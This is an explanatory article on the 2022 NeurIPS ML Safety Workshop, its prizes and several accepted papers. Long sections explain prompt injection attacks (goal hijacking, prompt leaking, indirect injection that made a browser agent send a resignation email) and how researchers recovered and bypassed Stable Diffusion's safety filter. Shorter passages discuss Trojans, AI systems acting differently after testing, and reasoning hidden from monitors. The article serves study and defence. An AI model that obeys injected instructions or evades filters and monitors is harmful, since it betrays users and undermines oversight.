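# The NeurIPS 2022 ML Safety Workshop organized by the Center for AI Safety

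## How the workshop was organized and what its prizes rewarded

The Workshop on Machine Learning Safety was a one-day online event on 9 December 2022, part of that year's Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, ran it. Researchers submitted papers on how to make machine learning systems safer, and the organizers offered $100,000 in prizes. Half of the money was for authors who explained how their work bears on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

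NeurIPS began in 1987 and is one of the leading conferences in machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, along with ICML and ICLR. The 2022 meeting ran from 28 November to 9 December, first in New Orleans and then online. Conferences matter more in this field than in most because researchers publish the majority of AI papers there. NeurIPS holds workshops alongside its main program of refereed papers and invited talks. Each workshop has its own organizers, who choose a theme, invite speakers, call for papers and decide which to accept. Their review is usually lighter than the main conference's, and authors often submit work they plan to revise and publish elsewhere.

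The conference chooses which workshops take place. Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*, reported that they accepted 63 of 106 proposals: 48 for New Orleans on 2 and 3 December, and 15 for an online day on 9 December. Proposers had three pages to describe the theme and two to describe the organizers. They had to name their speakers, estimate attendance and list a program committee in which nobody would review more than three papers. Reviewers weighed scientific merit and broader impact, and the chairs then balanced the selection across research areas. The safety workshop therefore had to compete for its place, but about three in five proposals were accepted, and reviewers judged the plan for the event, not the papers that would be presented there.

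Sedghi and colleagues' schedule lists the workshop among the online events of 9 December. The University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*, a notice about one of the prizewinning papers, gives the same date. On the video platform SlidesLive, NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022), a recording from the workshop, is dated 2 December. That was the first day of the in-person workshops, so the platform most likely applied one date to many recordings at once. The schedule and the Oxford notice are better evidence of when the workshop took place.

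NeurIPS scheduled the workshop from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. Central time, using the full seven hours allowed for an online workshop without an extension. The day included morning and afternoon poster sessions and a live panel discussion with the invited speakers. The SlidesLive recording lists three panelists, all academics. Sharon Li works on recognizing inputs unlike those in a model's training data, Bo Li on attacks against models, and Dorsa Sadigh on how robots can learn what people want. Other invited speakers may have given talks without joining the panel.

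### The organizers

The NeurIPS program named five organizers: Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. Hendrycks, who announced the workshop in July 2022, was the link to CAIS. He introduced himself in *ML Safety*, the abstract of a talk from about that time, as the center's director and a recent PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, where Song and Steinhardt had advised him. He was already well known for work with no particular connection to existential risk, including the GELU, a mathematical function he helped devise that is used in language models such as BERT and GPT.

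CAIS was new in 2022. It did its own research and also worked on field-building, which means trying to increase the number of people who work on a subject or to steer existing researchers towards it. A workshop at NeurIPS suited field-building because it introduced safety topics to people who were already attending the conference and gave them a place to present.

The organizers were close-knit. Two of them had supervised a third, and Carlini and Steinhardt had written a research agenda with Hendrycks the year before. Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, had helped organize an earlier safety workshop at ICLR.

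### The four areas

The workshop took its structure from a research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. In it, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) sorted the field's technical problems into four groups that they considered ready for research: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. The call for papers used the same groups.

Robustness means designing systems that stay reliable under attack or in highly unusual circumstances. For example, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, which the workshop accepted, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play Go against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 99% of games when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead, and more than half when KataGo searched enough to play at a near-superhuman level. High average performance is therefore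 poor evidence of worst-case performance, and Wang and colleagues concluded that a system that normally outplays people may still be less robust than they are.

Monitoring means detecting anomalies, malicious use and unintended model functions. It includes interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, and the search for Trojans. These are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a neural network and that stay dormant until a trigger appears. NeurIPS 2022 also hosted a $50,000 Trojan Detection Challenge, which the ML Safety Newsletter advertised together with the workshop. Contestants had to determine whether a network would suddenly change its behavior under unknown conditions, and the challenge's organizers had designed the Trojans to be hard to find.

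The organizers used "alignment" to mean building models that represent and safely optimize human values that are hard to specify. Specifying them is hard because anything a designer leaves out of the objective has no effect on what the model optimizes. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded only for speed gets no reward for steering around a vase. The organizers also included two other topics under alignment. One was corrigibility, which is an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. The other was preventing a system from adopting subgoals that its designers did not intend, such as acquiring resources because they would help with almost any task.

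Systemic safety differs from the other areas because it mostly uses machine learning as a tool for reducing danger. NeurIPS gave the examples of defending against cyberattacks, helping people cooperate and improving public servants' decisions. Forecasting might help with the last of these. The ML Safety Newsletter described Autocast, a set of questions for testing how well models predict world events. One question was whether North Korea would launch a missile with a range of at least 10,000 kilometers before 1 January 2023. A model that answered such questions reliably could help a government choose well in a crisis, including one involving AI.

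The first version of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* called this last area "External Safety" and described it as reducing deployment hazards. Hendrycks and colleagues later renamed it systemic safety but kept the description. By 2022 they had changed the description to reducing systemic hazards, and had redefined alignment from steering ML systems to reducing the hazards inherent in a model. The revised wording describes all four areas in the terms of safety engineering. Robustness is about withstanding hazards, monitoring is about identifying them, alignment is about reducing those that originate in the model, and systemic safety is about reducing those that originate in its surroundings.

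In practice the prize categories overlapped. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) wrote that simple inputs could leave the language model GPT-3 "misaligned", and they called their software an alignment framework, but the workshop gave them a prize for adversarial robustness.

### Was it the first of its kind?

When Hendrycks announced the workshop, he wrote that, to the organizers' knowledge, no earlier workshop at a top machine learning conference had emphasized existential risk and discussed it explicitly. ICLR, also a top machine learning conference, had hosted a workshop called Safe Machine Learning in 2019. Krakovna helped organize it, and its aim was to join near-term and long-term safety research. At the time, "long-term" research largely meant research on controlling very advanced AI, and many of the people who did it were worried about existential risk. The 2019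 workshop would therefore have refuted Hendrycks's claim if the claim had been about long-term safety rather than explicit discussion of existential risk.

Conferences on artificial intelligence as a whole had hosted similar events, two of them earlier in 2022. SafeAI (2022), which met online with the AAAI conference on 28 February and 1 March, invited short-term and long-term perspectives as well as ethical and legal questions. *The IJCAI-ECAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2022) summarized a two-day meeting in Vienna that July. Neither event is a clear counterexample, because researchers usually class AAAI and IJCAI as conferences on AI as a whole, and a long-term perspective need not include human extinction.

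The claim is therefore plausible only in a narrow sense that depends on the words "emphasize" and "explicitly", namely that no earlier workshop at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR had made existential risk a stated theme. Confirming this would require checking the programs of several hundred workshops, and Hendrycks's own wording shows that the organizers did not present the claim as certain.

Hendrycks wrote his announcement for readers already interested in AI safety. The organizers used milder language in the conference program, writing that "long-term and long-tail safety risks will grow in importance". Long-tail risks are those of rare but severe events, which include both a freak self-driving car accident and the end of humanity. An attendee who read only the program could have thought the workshop was about reliability. Several other workshops that day covered related topics, including one on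 trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning and one on trustworthy robotics. The organizers made the concern with existential risk explicit mainly through the prizes.

### What the prizes asked for

The organizers set aside $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers whose authors adequately explained how their work relates to existential risk from AI. To qualify for this risk-analysis award, authors had to engage with existing arguments for the risk or existing strategies for reducing it, not just mention the subject. The ML Safety Newsletter later described the condition as a discussion of how a paper relates to reducing "catastrophic or existential risks". This is considerably broader, since a catastrophe can kill millions of people and leave humanity's prospects intact. An author who found talk of extinction far-fetched could still have entered under the newsletter's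 wording.

Submissions closed on 30 September, eight days after the date the NeurIPS chairs had suggested to workshops. The conference required workshops to notify authors by 20 October, which left the organizers and reviewers less than three weeks to evaluate the papers.

The design is easy to understand as field-building, since it gave a researcher who worked on image classifiers and had never thought about existential risk a financial reason to read the arguments and write a response. However, the money might prompt authors to write about the subject without making them interested in it. An author could finish a paper as planned, add a page about extinction for the judges and never return to the subject. Requiring authors to engage with existing arguments offers some protection because it forces them to do some reading, but it doesn't show whether their next project was any different.

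A guide that Hendrycks published with a colleague in June, a month before the announcement, gives a clearer idea of what a good analysis might contain. In *X-risk analysis for AI research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) complained that much safety research aims to reduce existential risk, but the literature has no grounded discussion of risk to build on. They noted that existential risk from AI is often thought improbable, with some estimates in the single-digit percentages over the next century, but argued that even such a probability is high enough to justify preparing in advance.

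The guide has three parts. In the opening one Hendrycks and Mazeika review how engineers make today's systems safer, and borrow from hazard analysis, the methodical study of what could go wrong in an aircraft or a chemical plant. They break risk down roughly as follows:

risk ≈ hazard × exposure × vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, exposure is the extent to which a system encounters it, and vulnerability is how badly it damages the system when that happens. If people send a company's chatbot messages meant to make it misbehave, those messages are the hazard. Exposure falls if a filter catches most of them, and vulnerability falls if the chatbot ignores the ones that get through. Risk is the product of the three factors, so reducing any one of them to nearly zero removes most of the risk. Researchers can also say which factor a method acts on. Robustness research lowers vulnerability,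 monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment reduces the hazard that the model itself presents.

Hendrycks and Mazeika then turn to systems that do not exist yet. A paper written in 2022 can affect an AI system built decades later only indirectly. A method may survive into later systems, a benchmark may draw other researchers to a problem, or safety may become a normal part of how engineers design systems. An honest analyst has to state which of these routes they are relying on, and this step involves most of the guesswork.

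The rest of the guide is about the balance between safety and general capabilities. Many techniques that improve a model's behavior also make it more capable generally, and a more capable model may be more dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want research that improves safety relative to capabilities. This is the most contestable idea in the guide. For example, training a language model to follow instructions makes it easier to control, but also far more useful, which attracts investment and speeds up development. Whether such work counts as safety research depends on how one weighs these two effects, and nobody can measure either well. The requirement is still useful in practice because it prevents researchers from presenting just any improvement as a contribution to safety.

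The guide also includes a worksheet with questions for authors about the direct and indirect effects of their work, how far it relies on people behaving reliably, whether competition between developers would undermine it, and whether it would advance general capabilities.

For example, entrants with a hypothetical paper on finding Trojans might begin with the existing argument that an advanced AI system could behave well during testing and differently afterwards. They could then present Trojans as a small version of this problem that researchers can study now, and explain that better detection would reduce exposure to hidden behavior. They would have to admit that a Trojan detector might miss the behavior they fear, because that behavior would arise in training, whereas an attacker plants a Trojan on purpose. They could easily address concerns about capabilities, because a Trojan detector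 does little to make a network more powerful. The prize rules required only engagement with existing arguments or strategies, so entrants were free to structure their analyses differently.

### Winners, sums and funding

AE Studio, one of the winning teams, wrote in *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous* that the organizers accepted over one hundred papers and gave ten of them a best paper award. AE Studio is a software consultancy, and the essay partly advertises its services, but it had no obvious reason to misstate either number. If both are right, nearly one in ten accepted papers won, so the award is a weaker distinction than its name suggests.

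Two of the ten winners are confirmed by announcements from the institutions behind them. One is AE Studio's *Ignore Previous Prompt*, in which Perez and Ribeiro made GPT-3 depart from the instructions of the application it was running in. The other, *All's Well That Ends Well*, by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, is about preventing a learning system from causing side effects while it completes its task.

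AE Studio also mentioned winners from MIT, DeepMind and Berkeley, and singled out Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, by name. It is reasonable to guess that the Go paper by Wang and colleagues won a prize, since the workshop accepted it and Russell is one of its ten authors. But Russell has many collaborators, and the winner may have been another of their papers.

It is unclear from the AE Studio and Oxford announcements how much each winner received. An equal split of the $50,000 among ten papers would be $5,000 each, but the organizers may have ranked the winners or paid out less than they offered. For the risk-analysis awards, the names and number of winners, the sums paid and the content of the winning analyses have not been established. Those analyses would be the best evidence of whether the prize drew serious thought about existential risk from people outside the safety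 community.

The source of the workshop's prize money is also uncertain. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that funded a good deal of AI safety work, gave CAIS $1,433,000 for a fellowship, a robustness workshop and prizes for "safety-related competitions" at NeurIPS 2022. The grant page does not mention the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety. The phrase better fits the Trojan Detection Challenge at the same conference, which was a competition in the ordinary sense and had its own $50,000 to award, though a workshop that gives prizes could also count as a competition. The grant may have paid for the challenge, the workshop's prizes or both.

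## Two papers that tested deployed AI models

Two workshop papers tested AI models that the public was already using in 2022. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, one of the best paper winners, Perez and Ribeiro measured how often a user could make GPT-3 abandon the task that a developer had given it. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) attacked an image generator's undocumented filter to find its weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. They worked out what the filter blocked and found that it did not block violence at all.

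### Why GPT-3 confused input with instructions

Developers built applications on GPT-3 by writing a prompt that told the model what to do and adding whatever the user typed. A grammar checker could consist of a request to correct the text below, followed by the user's sentence. In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison showed on his blog that a translation service needed little more than this. The model receives the developer's words and the user's words as one continuous text, which makes the method both easy and insecure.

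Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form and the database runs it. Engineers fixed this by sending commands and data separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the same fix isn't available for language models. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. Training can make a model favor the developer's instructions, but it can't guarantee that the model will always follow them.

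Prompt injection is text that exploits this confusion to make a model depart from its application's instructions. Perez and Ribeiro studied two failures it causes. In goal hijacking, the model drops its assigned task for another, which in their tests was to print a particular phrase. In prompt leaking, it reveals the developer's instructions. The documentation for *PromptInject*, the software they wrote for the study, illustrates both with a grammar checker. The developer's prompt in this example forbids vulgar and political topics, but a hijacked model prints a hostile sentence.

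Leaking a prompt can also do harm. Willison pointed out that a start-up's prompt could be its most valuable secret, and Perez and Ribeiro added that an attacker who has read the instructions can plan a better attack.

### What the tests measured

PromptInject assembles attacks from interchangeable parts. It takes an application's prompt and fills the slot for user input with an instruction to abandon the task. It can also vary the text the attacker wants the model to print, the characters separating the attack from the developer's words, and the model's settings. This let Perez and Ribeiro change one part at a time and see which mattered. They used 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples and five GPT-3 models.

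*Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) describes how Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen scored replies when they reran PromptInject in 2022. They compared each reply with the attacker's text for goal hijacking, and with the application's prompt for prompt leaking. They used Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, converted to a scale on which 100 means identical. An attack counted as successful if its score passed a threshold. Perez and Ribeiro may have used a different rule. Any rule of this kind could miss a leak if the model paraphrased its secret instructions.

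With a hostile target phrase, goal hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time against text-davinci-002, the most capable model in the test. The rate was 70.0% with a harmless phrase and 49.3% with a call to violence. GPT-3 was apparently somewhat resistant to printing hateful text, but not to changing tasks. The rate ranged from 35.7% to 43.6% depending on the wording of the attack. Separating characters had a larger effect, raising the rate from 43.6% without them to 58.6% with ten and 56.4% with twenty.

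Prompt leaking was rarer and depended heavily on wording. The least effective wording worked 2.9% of the time and the most effective 23.6%. With 35 applications, 2.9% amounts to a single application. The difference between ten and twenty separating characters is smaller than that and probably means nothing, but the eightfold difference in leaking is much harder to dismiss. A developer who had tried only the weakest wording would have wrongly concluded that the application did not leak its prompt.

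The table gives the goal hijacking rates for each GPT-3 model in the two studies. Ada is the smallest model and Davinci the largest.

| Model | Perez and Ribeiro | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 13.8% | 26% |
| Babbage | 29.5% | 31% |
| Curie | 23.8% | 18% |
| Davinci, version 1 | 30.5% | not tested |
| Davinci, version 2 | 58.6% | not tested |
| Davinci, version 3 | not tested | 24.3% |

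Perez and Ribeiro concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable. A plausible reason, given by Sandoval and colleagues, is that a model has to be able to follow arbitrary instructions before an attacker's instructions can divert it. When they tested GPT-2, an older and weaker model, it tended to write something related to the attack without carrying it out, and goal hijacking succeeded only 7.9% of the time.

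The evidence for a steady trend is weaker. Babbage was more vulnerable than the larger Curie in both studies. Sandoval and colleagues wrote that Davinci appeared four times as vulnerable as Ada, but Ada's rate is slightly higher in their table. The fall from 58.6% to 24.3% between two versions of Davinci does not prove that OpenAI had improved its defenses, since the two teams may have averaged over different sets of attacks.

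GPT-3 was deployed commercially, but the study's 35 applications were examples for developers, not finished products, and a company could have added its own checks. Perez and Ribeiro did establish that the attacks required no technical skill. GPT-3 also chose its words partly at random, so an attack that failed once might work if the user tried it again.

### What the paper contributed

Prompt injection was already public knowledge when Perez and Ribeiro posted the paper on 17 November 2022. The Decoder, a technology news site, had reported that Twitter users were derailing a GPT-3 bot that posted remote jobs. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* says the company privately reported the vulnerability to OpenAI on 3 May. Preamble had an interest in being first, but it published the emails. The paper's contribution was therefore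 to name two kinds of failure, measure them and release software that others could use to do the same.

*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adopted goal hijacking and prompt leaking as the two main aims of prompt injection and credited the PromptInject paper. Sandoval and colleagues used PromptInject to repeat the original measurements and test a defense. They put tags around the user's text and trained small GPT-3 models not to obey anything between the tags. Goal hijacking fell to zero on Ada, Babbage and Curie. However, the test attacks came from the same framework that had inspired the training, so the result is little evidence of how well the defense would work against new kinds of attack.

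The paper's influence on later work is harder to establish. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) includes a plain request to ignore the task as one of its standard attacks, but Twitter users had circulated that trick before Perez and Ribeiro wrote about it. In *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues studied the same weakness through a worldwide competition, which might well have taken place without Perez and Ribeiro's paper. Sandoval and colleagues claimed that their own work had influenced methods at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they gave no evidence and did not post their study until September 2025.

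### Prompt injection in 2025 and 2026

In the 2022 tests, the attacker was the user, and the likely victim was the company that ran the application. The danger grew when developers turned models into agents that read email, browse the web and act on a person's behalf. An outsider can now leave instructions in a message or on a web page for someone's agent to read, an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

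OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that OpenAI staged to test its own browser agent. A user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent opened a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

Other attacks have happened outside the laboratory, or at least in commercial products. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) listed working exploits that vendors had confirmed, including one that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking on anything. It also cited a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026)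 reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency. The same month, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described how four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days.

Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. OpenAI trained a language model to generate attacks on its browser agent, let it test them in a simulator, and then trained the agent against the ones that worked. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the documentation for the models that followed, noted further improvement against indirect injection.

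These results count against the idea that vulnerability simply rises with capability. Sandoval and colleagues wrote that research from 2024 and 2025 had confirmed this pattern, but Damianakis and Psounis reported that a model's weaknesses depend more on its family and training than on its capability. The 2022 tests probably reflect an early stage in which models had learned to follow instructions but had not yet learned which sources to obey.

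A good benchmark score is still limited comfort. When Damianakis and Psounis compared common benchmarks with an open competition, they found that the competitors preferred kinds of attack that the benchmarks underrepresented. Only about 2% of distinct submissions succeeded in the two competitions they examined, far below the rates for GPT-3. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the competitors faced defended systems and submitted many failed drafts. And a low rate per attempt protects little against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of about 87%:

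1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why security engineers care about the worst case.

Few specialists expect a complete fix for prompt injection. OpenAI wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, quoted a similar judgment from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes lists of software security risks. David C went further and argued that engineers should assume an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and should limit what it can do when that happens. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. Ordinary software can enforce that rule even if the model fails. The rule makes agents less useful, since people want them to read messages and act on them.

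### What the Stable Diffusion filter blocked

Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions. Its developer, Stability AI, released it to the public on 22 August 2022, while the makers of comparable models such as DALL·E and Imagen kept theirs closed. Anyone could build an application on it, including one for children. The release included a filter for explicit images but no documentation of which images it blocked, so Rando and colleagues had to work this out from the code of version 1.4.

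The filter examines the finished image, not the user's request. It relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and phrases into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode their content. Here each list has 768 numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures and their captions, so a picture gets an embedding close to that of a phrase that describes it. The developers of the filter could therefore store the embeddings of 17 phrases and compare every new image with each of them. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

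similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a is the embedding of the image and b is the embedding of a stored concept. The formula multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22, and the filter blacks out an image if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold.

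Three more embeddings make the filter stricter. If an image is close to one of these, all 17 thresholds fall by 0.01. Suppose an image scores 0.185 on a concept with a threshold of 0.19. It would normally pass, but with the lower threshold of 0.18 the filter would block it. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix makes the adjustment in the opposite case, apparently by mistake.)

The developers had published the embeddings but not the phrases behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the phrases by running a long list of candidate words through CLIP and looking for matches. They identified 15 of the 17 exactly and came close on the other two. A list they learned of afterwards confirmed the result. All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex. The three that tightened the filter all described children.

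The filter therefore did not cover violence, gore, or other disturbing content such as images of starvation. Its extra protection for children only lowered the thresholds for sexual content, so it did not stop violent images of children either. Stable Diffusion also did not restrict realistic pictures of real people in invented situations, which OpenAI prohibited in DALL·E at the time. Rando and colleagues also found that users could bypass the filter even for the sexual content it targeted.

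The filter also blocked harmless images. It blocked 8 of 15 images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP evidently placed pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden concepts. Fifteen images are too few for a reliable rate, and Rando and colleagues did not claim to have tested the filter exhaustively. But the finding about violence doesn't depend on sampling, because it follows from the list of concepts.

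### What the researchers recommended, and what followed

Rando and colleagues objected to the secrecy as much as to the gaps. Developers who wrongly assumed that the filter caught violent images had no reason to add their own filter for them. When Rando and colleagues shared their findings, the people responsible for the model agreed that the filter was far from perfect and explained that they had hidden the phrases to spare users from explicit language. Rando and colleagues considered this a legitimate reason but thought the harm from secrecy outweighed it. The secrecy also gave little protection, since recovering the phrases took about a minute of computing.

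Rando and colleagues drew their recommendations from computer security. They said developers should document their safety measures, name a contact to whom outsiders can report problems, and keep a public record of known failures, as the security community does for software. Developers should also release models in stages, so that researchers can find faults before the public does. Stability AI had planned to do this, but its public release came only 12 days after the limited one, and the filter became available three days before the public release. Finally, they recommended considering safety from the start, and argued that removing harmful images from the training data would probably work much better than any filter on the output.

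It is unconfirmed whether the paper won one of the workshop's prizes. Its text mentions neither the workshop nor an award, but Rando and colleagues were still revising it in October 2022, probably before the organizers chose the winners.

Later researchers used the paper. *Prompting4Debugging* (2023), which introduced a tool for finding faults in the safeguards of image generators, cited it as evidence that such tools were necessary. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) included it in a survey of red-teaming methods. There is no comparable evidence that the paper led Stability AI or any other company to change a filter.

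Research on safeguards has moved beyond checking finished images. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) distinguished detection, which the Stable Diffusion filter does, from removal. Removal means steering the model away from unwanted content while it generates an image, or retraining it to stop producing such content. This is closer to what Rando and colleagues had asked for, though they preferred cleaning the data before training to altering the model afterward. Some systems also check the written request, as DALL·E already did in 2022. The 2024 survey covered both filters and removal and noted that public image generators often used filters. That is weak evidence of how the leading generators work in 2026, and it is unclear how many of their developers publish a full list of what they block.

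## Accepted papers on interpretability, side effects and debate

Rando and colleagues could work out what Stable Diffusion's filter blocked because its rules amounted to a list of 17 concepts, but a language model contains no such list. Its behavior comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what computations those numbers perform. The workshop accepted one of the most detailed studies of this kind up to that time, on how a model finishes a single type of sentence. It also accepted two alignment papers with more practical aims. One was about preventing a learning system from causing damage that nobody told it to avoid, and the other was about helping people judge answers they can't easily check.

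### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary" when it has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Mary is the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. (Kevin Wang, who led this study, is not the Wang of the Go paper.)

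They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, probably because there the right name had to be more probable than every other word, not just the wrong name.

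Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln(P(Mary) / P(John))

The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

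GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At each position in the text, an attention head assigns weights to the words so far, copies some information from the heavily weighted ones, and adds it to a running store of numbers that later layers use. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 144 heads account for most of the model's performance on this task, and sorted them into seven groups.

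In the example, duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend mostly to the first "John" and record its position, which marks the name as a repeat. Previous token heads and induction heads also detect the repeat, but in two steps. Previous token heads store at "went" the fact that "John" came just before it, and induction heads at the second "John" then retrieve that information.

The remaining steps happen at the last word, "to", where the model must produce the next word. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use the signal from the second "John" to make the next group, the name mover heads, give less weight to John. The name mover heads then put most of their weight on "Mary" and copy that name to the output. In effect, the model lists the names, removes any that appear twice and outputs the one that is left.

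The signal mostly encodes where the repeated name is in the sentence, like a pointer in a computer program, rather than which name it is. When Wang and colleagues altered the positions that the early heads passed on, performance fell almost as much as when they disrupted the S-inhibition heads directly. When they changed the repeated name but kept it in the same place, performance barely changed.

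The remaining two groups were unexpected. Negative name mover heads push the output away from the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence in the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that this limits the loss from mistakes during training. Backup name mover heads do little until someone disables the ordinary name movers, and then take over their function.

### How well the circuit explains the model

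The researchers found these heads with a method they named path patching, starting at the model's output and working backward. They ran the model on the Mary sentence and again on a version with three unrelated names. Then they inserted one head's output from the second run into the first, but only along the direct path to the component they were studying. If the logit difference dropped, that head had been supplying information the component used.

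To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with an average that carried no information about which name was repeated. The circuit alone achieved a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. This is a good result, but it doesn't mean they had explained 87% of what the model does, because a circuit can perform the task and still omit parts that the model also uses.

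The backup heads show how this can happen. Disabling all three name mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, in which they removed the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M and compared what was left:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Here F is the average logit difference. A complete circuit should perform about as well as the full model when the same heads are removed from both. The gap between them was small when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole group at a time, but it reached 3.09 when they searched for the most damaging sets. That is nearly as large as the model's entire preference for the right name. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as badly in that search, and clearly worse in the easier tests. Surprisingly, the simpler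 circuit came closer to the full model's performance when nothing else was removed, with a difference of 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit.

Wang and colleagues found better evidence that the explanation is at least partly right by testing a prediction. If the model finds the answer by eliminating repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, the model rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead, as a control, lowered the error rate to 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

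Wang and colleagues also did not study GPT-2 small's MLPs, the layers between its attention layers that process each position separately. However, the model could not do the task when they disabled all of the MLPs after the first. A preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, suggested that its attention heads behave in more complicated ways.

### Reverse-engineering since 2022

Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* chose it in May 2026 partly because the results could be compared with earlier work on the circuit. The circuit is now so well known that GPT-5 can describe it from memory, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) documents. The model wrongly credited the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. An AI agent that appears to discover the circuit may therefore only be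 recalling it.

Doubts have also grown about what such explanations prove. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that standard statistics detected brain activity related to human emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argued that AI researchers have the same problem, because their methods can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommended testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. Wang and colleagues had partly done this by comparing their circuit with a simpler one.

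Wang and colleagues presented their work as evidence that people could eventually understand large models in the same way. Two leading companies have since put less effort into that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Arthur Conmy, who had helped find the GPT-2 circuit, was a coauthor. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had aimed to break models into understandable components and describe how these interact, roughly as Wang and colleagues did for one task. Lindsey wrote that the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

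Lindsey gave several reasons for the change. Anthropic needs interpretability to investigate misbehavior that has already occurred. Reading what a model writes may also become a less reliable way to catch problems, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without visible reasoning. A monitor that detects a dangerous intention inside such a model would be useful even if nobody could explain the rest of the model.

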